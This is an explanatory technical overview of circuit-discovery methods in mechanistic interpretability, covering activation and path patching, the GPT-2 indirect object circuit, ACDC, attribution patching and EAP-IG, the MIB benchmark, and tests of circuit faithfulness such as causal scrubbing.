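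The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". A corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the property of interest. For example, "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" repeats no name. A suitable metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Activation patching then takes four steps:

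1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric $m$.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace the activation $a_n$ of one component $n$ with the stored value, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Repeat step 3 for each component, and average over many pairs of prompts.

The effect of component $n$ is

$$\text{effect}(n) = m(\text{clean},\ a_n := a_n^{\text{corr}}) - m(\text{clean}).$$

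A large negative effect means that the component was carrying information the model needed for its answer.

The corrupted prompt largely determines which components the experiment can find. Suppose it replaced only "Mary" with "Alice", giving "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is repeated in both versions, so a head that detects the repetition has nearly the same activation in both. Patching that head changes almost nothing, so the experiment would miss it even if it were important.

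Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and see which activations restore the answer. The two directions give different results when a model has redundant parts. If either of two heads is enough for the task, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one in a fully corrupted run brings the correct answer back.

### What to replace an activation with

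The replacement value matters too. For example, a head might output 10 when a name is repeated, and 5 or 7, depending on the names, when none is. A later component subtracts 8, and a positive result indicates repetition.

| Replacement | Head's output | After subtracting 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −8 |
| Mean over prompts with a repeated name | 10 | 2 |
| Mean over prompts without one | 6 | −2 |
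| Resampling from one prompt without one | 5 or 7 | −3 or −1 |

Zero ablation produces −8, a value the later component never receives in ordinary use, so any damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Mean ablation removes what varies across the averaged prompts and keeps what they share, so averaging over prompts that all repeat a name removes nothing here. Resampling, also called activation patching, always inserts a value that the model actually produces, but that value carries its own information, which can push the model towards a different answer.

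Researchers disagree about whether to replace activations with zeros, means or resampled values. Conmy and colleagues favour resampling and cite an argument by Lawrence Chan and others that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could have. But in their tests on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, zero ablation recovered the circuits perfectly while resampling did poorly. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also use resampling but expect that means would usually give similar results.

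### Patching a single path

Patching a head's output changes everything downstream of it. A large effect does not reveal whether the head acts on the logits directly or by way of another head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to tell these apart. To measure the direct effect of a sending head $h$ on a receiver $r$, such as the queries of a later head, they run the model four times:

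1. On the corrupted prompt, storing all activations.
2. On the clean prompt, storing all activations.
3. On the clean prompt, with $h$ set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. They record the value that $r$ would now take.
4. On the clean prompt, with only $r$ set to that recorded value and everything after it free to change.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from $h$ to $r$ that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open and count as direct. The fourth run shows how much the change at $r$ affects the answer.

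### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used this method to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the last clause and John is its subject. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, so the correct name was typically about 35 times as probable as the other.

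A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does roughly this with 26 heads.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" from the word before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
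| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

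Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the logits and working backwards. For each head, they patched the direct path from its output at the final position to the logits, using activations from corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's output-value matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

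Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from making overconfident predictions, which would produce a high training loss whenever they were wrong.

The name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", so something must direct their attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), attend from the final "to" to the second "John".

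What these heads pass on could be the name to avoid or the place to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some of these swapped the positions of the two names, and others used different names in the same positions. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the names are reversed. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than the name itself. It also seems to be relative position, since adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference.

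Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" pointed to two kinds of head as the source of the position signal. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where a previous-token head has copied information about "John". Normally an induction head would promote "went" as the next token, but here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of these induction heads also pass the usual test for such heads on repeated random tokens, so the same head can do different jobs in different circuits. They did not work out how an induction head's output comes to encode position.

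Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check for missed copies of the name movers, they ablated all three at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating the path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads had taken over the copying, and that one of the negative heads had even begun to help. They kept the eight strongest replacement heads, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of these resemble name movers even in the intact model, while the others behave in various ways, such as copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and so rewards robustness to missing parts.

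These heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, as this account implies, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. A similar sentence about John left the error rate at 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

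The main gap is the MLP layers, which the study left intact. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the ability. In a brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium, the study also found a small set of heads acting on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### Automatic search with ACDC

The indirect object circuit took many rounds of patching, with a person deciding each time where to look next. Conmy and colleagues automated this part in an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It begins with the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each component it tries replacing one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted run. It deletes the edge for good if

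$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph, $e$ is the edge and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of output probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

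Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on behaviours that people had already explained by hand. In one, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. The earlier study had identified all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC deletes edges as it goes, so it treats redundant components differently from a method that patches one component at a time. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, $\max(a, b)$, both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either signal alone leaves the output at 1, so both look unimportant. If ACDC tests $a$ first, it deletes $a$ but keeps $b$, because deleting $b$ as well would change the output from 1 to 0. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only one of two equally good mechanisms, and the order of testing determines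 which. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

The algorithm also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. It found none of the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, because removing them increases that difference. It did find them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but only at very low thresholds. Results on other tasks changed with the metric and the type of ablation, so a researcher without a known circuit for comparison would have trouble choosing the settings.

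### Estimating effects from gradients

Each test of an edge requires a run of the model, so testing many edges soon takes too much computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each one on a single pair of prompts would take 2.7 billion runs.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying that rate by the full size of the change gives

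$$\text{effect}(n) \approx \left(a_n^{\text{corr}} - a_n^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every activation. The number of passes therefore stays the same however many components the model has.

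*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the estimate to edges. To score an edge from $u$ to $v$, edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so the same gradient is used for every edge into $v$. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

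EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is surprising because its estimates were poor. For a small model that completes documentation for Python code, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and overestimated them by about a factor of two. Rough estimates can still rank the few important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on that model.

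### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient describes the metric only near the clean activation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, with a score of $s$ for one and 0 for the other. The share of attention on the first position is

$$A(s) = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 1}, \qquad \frac{dA}{ds} = A(1 - A).$$

Let $s$ be 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and take $A$ as the metric. Patching $s$ lowers $A$ from 0.9997 to 0.119, a true effect of −0.880. But the curve of $A$ against $s$ is almost flat at $s = 8$, where its gradient is 0.000335. Attribution patching therefore gives an estimate of $-10 \times 0.000335 = -0.003$, which is more than 250 times too small. The score would appear irrelevant even though it controls where the head attends.

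Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean value. With five steps, the points in the example are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| $s$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2500 | 0.1050 | 0.0177 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

The average is 0.0751, so the estimate becomes −0.751, much closer to −0.880. In a full model, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on the blend. It can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a metric, which plain EAP cannot do because the divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient there is also zero.

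In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG improved on EAP most where EAP did worst. On a task that requires a verb to agree with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet … are"), EAP gave a low score to an essential edge, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. Many of the heads it selected had no connection back to the input, and after Hanna and colleagues removed them, nothing remained of its circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG kept the essential edge. On indirect object identification, however, both estimates gave clearly worse circuits than real patching did when the metric was the logit difference.

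Kramár and colleagues fix the flat-curve problem differently, by recomputing the attention shares exactly after each change to a query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the computation. This removes the error in the example, and doing it for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also describe a separate failure, which occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component may raise the metric directly by 10 and lower it by 9.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.975 = 0.025$, a twentieth of the true effect. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, so that the two parts no longer cancel in every estimate. They then patch the highest-ranked components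 to rule out any with wrongly high scores. Wrongly low scores are harder to catch, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

| Method | Approximate cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Patching every edge | One forward pass per edge, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small |
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge tested, usually thousands |
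| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | About five times EAP, with five steps |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | Steps multiplied by the number of layers |

### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Early comparisons of circuit-finding methods treated circuits that people had found by hand as the correct answer, although those circuits were incomplete. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), instead scores methods by how well their circuits work. The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC test set. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

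Each method has to supply circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, where $k$ is the proportion of the model's edges, from 0.1% to 100%. For each one, the benchmark computes a faithfulness score $f$, which is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the logit difference of the intact model. Two summaries follow:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk.$$

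The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuit does the task, so higher is better. The table gives some CMD scores, all measured with activations resampled from a paired prompt.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, hard ARC |
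|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Selecting whole components did badly because including a component brings in all of its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, patching every edge did much worse on Qwen than the methods that only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for patching because it is so slow. They also point out that measuring each edge separately may not predict the effect of ablating thousands of edges together.

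One further model was trained to contain a known circuit, so the edges themselves could be checked against it. By chance, a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit would outrank a randomly chosen edge from outside it 50% of the time. It did so 81% of the time under the layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG, but only 28% of the time under exact patching.

CMD gives little weight to circuits small enough to read. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges, about 320 in GPT-2 small, occupy only a hundredth of the range of $k$, so a method whose circuits of that size recovered nothing would score only about 0.01 worse. The near-perfect scores in the table are therefore weak evidence about the smallest circuits.

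CPR has a different problem because it can exceed 1. For instance, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can promote the right name more strongly than the full model does. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its importance scores by training, ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6. Its circuits are very good at isolating parts that promote the right answer, but they exaggerate this effect too much to describe the model closely.

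Most other improvements refine EAP-IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods and lowered the CMD for Qwen on multiple-choice questions from 0.05 to 0.04. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples. This matched or slightly beat the best baseline in several settings, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps, and reports that this works well for edges between heads and MLP layers as well as for individual neurons.

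A list of high-scoring edges is not yet a circuit, though people often treat it as one. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) used EAP-IG to compare ordinary 7-billion-parameter models with versions retrained to fill in masked tokens in any order. It kept the top 1,000 edges of each model and called them summaries of attribution, not complete circuits. The scores are also averaged over a dataset, so one graph can blend several mechanisms.

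### Learning to search

All these methods start again from nothing for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, asks whether a program can learn to find circuits in general. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The agent sees a graph of GPT-2 small's edges along with their EAP-IG scores, their layers and the faithfulness of the current circuit. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. The reward for a step is the change in

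$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f),$$

where $k$ of the original $K$ edges remain, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness (here based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence), $\tau$ is the target for $f$, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The agent gains by cutting edges until faithfulness falls below the target, after which a large penalty applies.

Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours, with four versions each of indirect object identification, comparing years, and completing Python documentation. Without further training, the agent found circuits for seven new behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, acronyms and simple logical arguments. The circuits' faithfulness ranged from 0.83 to nearly 1. Researchers had already identified the important components for six of the seven behaviours, and the agent's circuits contained all or nearly all of them,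 including 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.

Brief extra training on each new behaviour made the circuits smaller and most of them more faithful. Agents trained from scratch on the same behaviour for more than twice as long kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges. This is good evidence that the first agent had learned something general about pruning from its earlier training.

It did not make the agent the best method for a single behaviour. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, with forward passes in brackets. In the last three rows, the agent's results reflect the extra training, but the bracketed counts do not include it.

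| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Comparing years | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | not reached | 290 (2,446) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (9,599) | 2,000 | 700 (2,551) |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of ten behaviours. The exception was recalling a country's capital, where its best faithfulness was 0.72, compared with 0.89 for the agent. EAP-IG needs almost no computation and does well when a behaviour depends mostly on a few edges, but it keeps thousands of edges when the behaviour is spread across many.

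Training the agent took about 600,000 forward passes. Based on the averages Khadka reports, using it without extra training would save around 5,800 passes per behaviour compared with ACDC, so the savings would offset the initial training after roughly 100 behaviours. The extra training adds about 40,000 passes for each new behaviour, which is more than ACDC uses in total, so with that step the agent always uses more passes than ACDC.

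The agent also depends on EAP-IG to first narrow the graph to 3,000 candidate edges. It does more than follow the EAP-IG scores, since 30% to 50% of the edges it keeps would not be among the same number of top-scoring edges, and removing them usually lowers faithfulness. But it cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG has removed, which is why Khadka had to leave out induction. In GPT-2 small, a faithful induction circuit was possible only with around 16,000 candidate edges, half of the graph, even though two heads are enough to explain the algorithm.

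## Testing whether a circuit explains a behaviour

Every search method returns a circuit, whether or not that circuit explains anything. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking their indirect object circuit, and most later tests are variations on them:

- Faithfulness: with everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit behaves much like the full model. A circuit that lacks a necessary part fails this.
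- Completeness: the circuit contains all the parts that the model uses for the behaviour. A circuit with only one of two redundant mechanisms can be faithful, but it is not complete.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no irrelevant parts. Without this criterion the whole model would be an ideal circuit, since it is perfectly faithful and complete.

### Calculating the scores

Researchers now usually measure faithfulness on the scale that Mueller and colleagues used in their benchmark. Let $m$ be the metric, averaged over the prompts. Write $C$ for the circuit with everything else ablated, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated. Then

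$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 2.6. The score is $2.4/2.8 \approx 0.86$, so the circuit recovers about 86% of the behaviour. If the fully ablated model had scored 1.5, the same circuit would have recovered only $1.1/1.5 \approx 73\%$. The score can exceed 1, as in the benchmark, and it falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model, so it is not a true percentage.

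For completeness, Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical mechanisms, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either succeeds. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, one removes the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,|.$$

If a circuit is complete, removing any set of its components $K$ from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar performance. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that can each do the task alone, and the proposed circuit includes only $C_1$. If $K$ is all of $C_1$, the proposed circuit has nothing left, but the model still succeeds by using $C_2$, so the proposed circuit is incomplete.

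*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a version that needs less computation. It ablates the whole circuit and calculates the normalised score of the remainder, which should ideally be 0. If ablating the circuit in the example above left a logit difference of 0.9, the score would be $0.7/2.8 = 0.25$, so a quarter of the behaviour would survive without the circuit. This version makes the same comparison for only one choice of $K$, so it can miss problems that appear only when part of the circuit is ablated.

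Minimality also needs a set $K$. Removing part of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ still works, so Wang and colleagues count a head as necessary if removing it has an effect after some set $K$ of other heads has been removed.

### How the indirect object circuit scored

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which gives the 87% reported earlier, a plain ratio with no subtraction for the ablated model. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative name movers and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. The simpler circuit was within 0.1 of the model, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete account.

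The completeness test distinguished the full circuit from the simpler one. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, such as all the name movers, from both circuit and model, the full circuit's performance changed roughly as the model's did. The simpler circuit deteriorated much more than the model because it had no backup heads. But both circuits did similarly badly under a greedy search, which chose heads to remove one at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained why removing them has this effect.

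In the minimality test, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

### How the score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads, replacing their activations with averages and treating each token position separately. Ablating individual connections instead raised the median score well above 100%. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. The score was also higher when the repeated name came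 first in the sentence, and it rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.25 \approx 89\%$. Averaging the two prompts' separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

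A circuit can also have a good average score while failing on individual prompts, because prompts where it overshoots cancel out prompts where it falls short. For the indirect object circuit, the middle half of the prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. The most extreme scores probably come from dividing by a logit difference near zero, but that would not explain the wide spread in the middle half.

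Some of these choices change what the test measures. Averages over sentences with the same structure preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so a faithful circuit must also include the parts that supply it.

Which edges a circuit needs depends on the ablation method, which explains why zero ablation had seemed to do better than resampling on Conmy and colleagues' two tiny models. One of these models calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only each token's position. Position is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so resampling leaves it intact and a search can discard the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the search has to keep the edge. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. When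 Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that resampling requires as the correct answer, all three search methods they tried recovered those edges perfectly.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in tests of circuits made of edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this practice raised accuracy on a copying task by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. For the indirect object circuit, by contrast, switching from heads to edges raised the score, so no general correction will convert one kind of result into the other. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a proposed circuit of edges by ablating edges.

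### When later layers compensate

Ablating a part can understate what it does because later parts may make up for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup name movers are the best-known example. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had caused it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause, at least in that model.

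One study tested a model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

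In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit after ablating the head. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

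Part of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. With $\Delta d$ for the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d.$$

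For example, if a logit is 15, ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 0.5 to zero, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. On average across many layers, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, by a measure that Rushing and Nanda regard as rough.

Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping. This makes the size of an ablation effect a poor measure of a head's contribution. The problem is smaller when deciding which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still rank near the top even if ablation understates their effects. Ablation is more likely to miss heads near the cut-off and heads whose loss the model fully repairs. Rushing and Nanda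 suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most, or holding layer normalisation's divisor fixed.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness shows whether a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour, but does not test claims about what those parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that can test both. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of calculations and states which part of the model carries out each one. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable.

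Suppose a model takes three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that activation $A$ only records whether the first number is greater than 3. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the value of $A$ from one input should work equally well in the other. If an activation doesn't matter according to the explanation, its value from any input should work. Causal scrubbing works back from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once, using many different inputs. If the explanation is right, the model's average performance should hardly change.

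Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the proposed explanation, two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and whether it starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance when the explanation also included claims about how the first two heads get their information. It kept 84% when the added claims were about the third head instead, and 72% when both sets were included. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, which gives the test more chances to expose an error in it.

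The better-known test, reported in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, concerned two induction heads in a two-layer model and used text selected because induction was likely to help on it. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 difference that the scrubbed model recovers.

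The initial explanation was the standard one from Elhage and colleagues, in which the first layer affects only the induction head's keys, through the previous-token head. It recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised it in steps:

| What the explanation allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
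| Also the average effect of other first-layer heads on nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matching on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads work normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of these heads only add information about the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision adds that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation predictably. The second allows the induction head to attend more to places where more than one token matches. The remaining gap came largely from first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. If "Democratic" has occurred three times, such a head spreads its attention over all three, but it copies the same information as it would by attending only to the latest one.

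The version that let four heads work normally scored highest, mostly because it contains fewer claims. An explanation that permits no replacements would score 100%. The researchers preferred the last version, which specifies more about the heads and still recovers 86%. The standard account therefore describes the main route reasonably well, but it poorly captures everything that determines where these heads attend.

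A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. The method cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores parts working against the behaviour, since scrambling those parts may improve performance and offset errors elsewhere. One of its creators later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what a percentage of "loss explained" meant. Low scores were one reason Redwood stopped working on interpretability.

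### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of the remainder no longer varies with that of the full model.
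- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these to four published circuits and to two circuits in models whose weights came from a compiler instead of training.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
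| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small did worse than the induction and documentation circuits, which come from very small models. Removing about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, or around half of those in the circuit for comparing years, reduced faithfulness only slightly. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head mattered after some other set had been removed, whereas Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where removing a redundant edge has no visible effect.

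The equivalence test does not measure how closely a circuit matches the model. A circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no clear departure from equivalence or independence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

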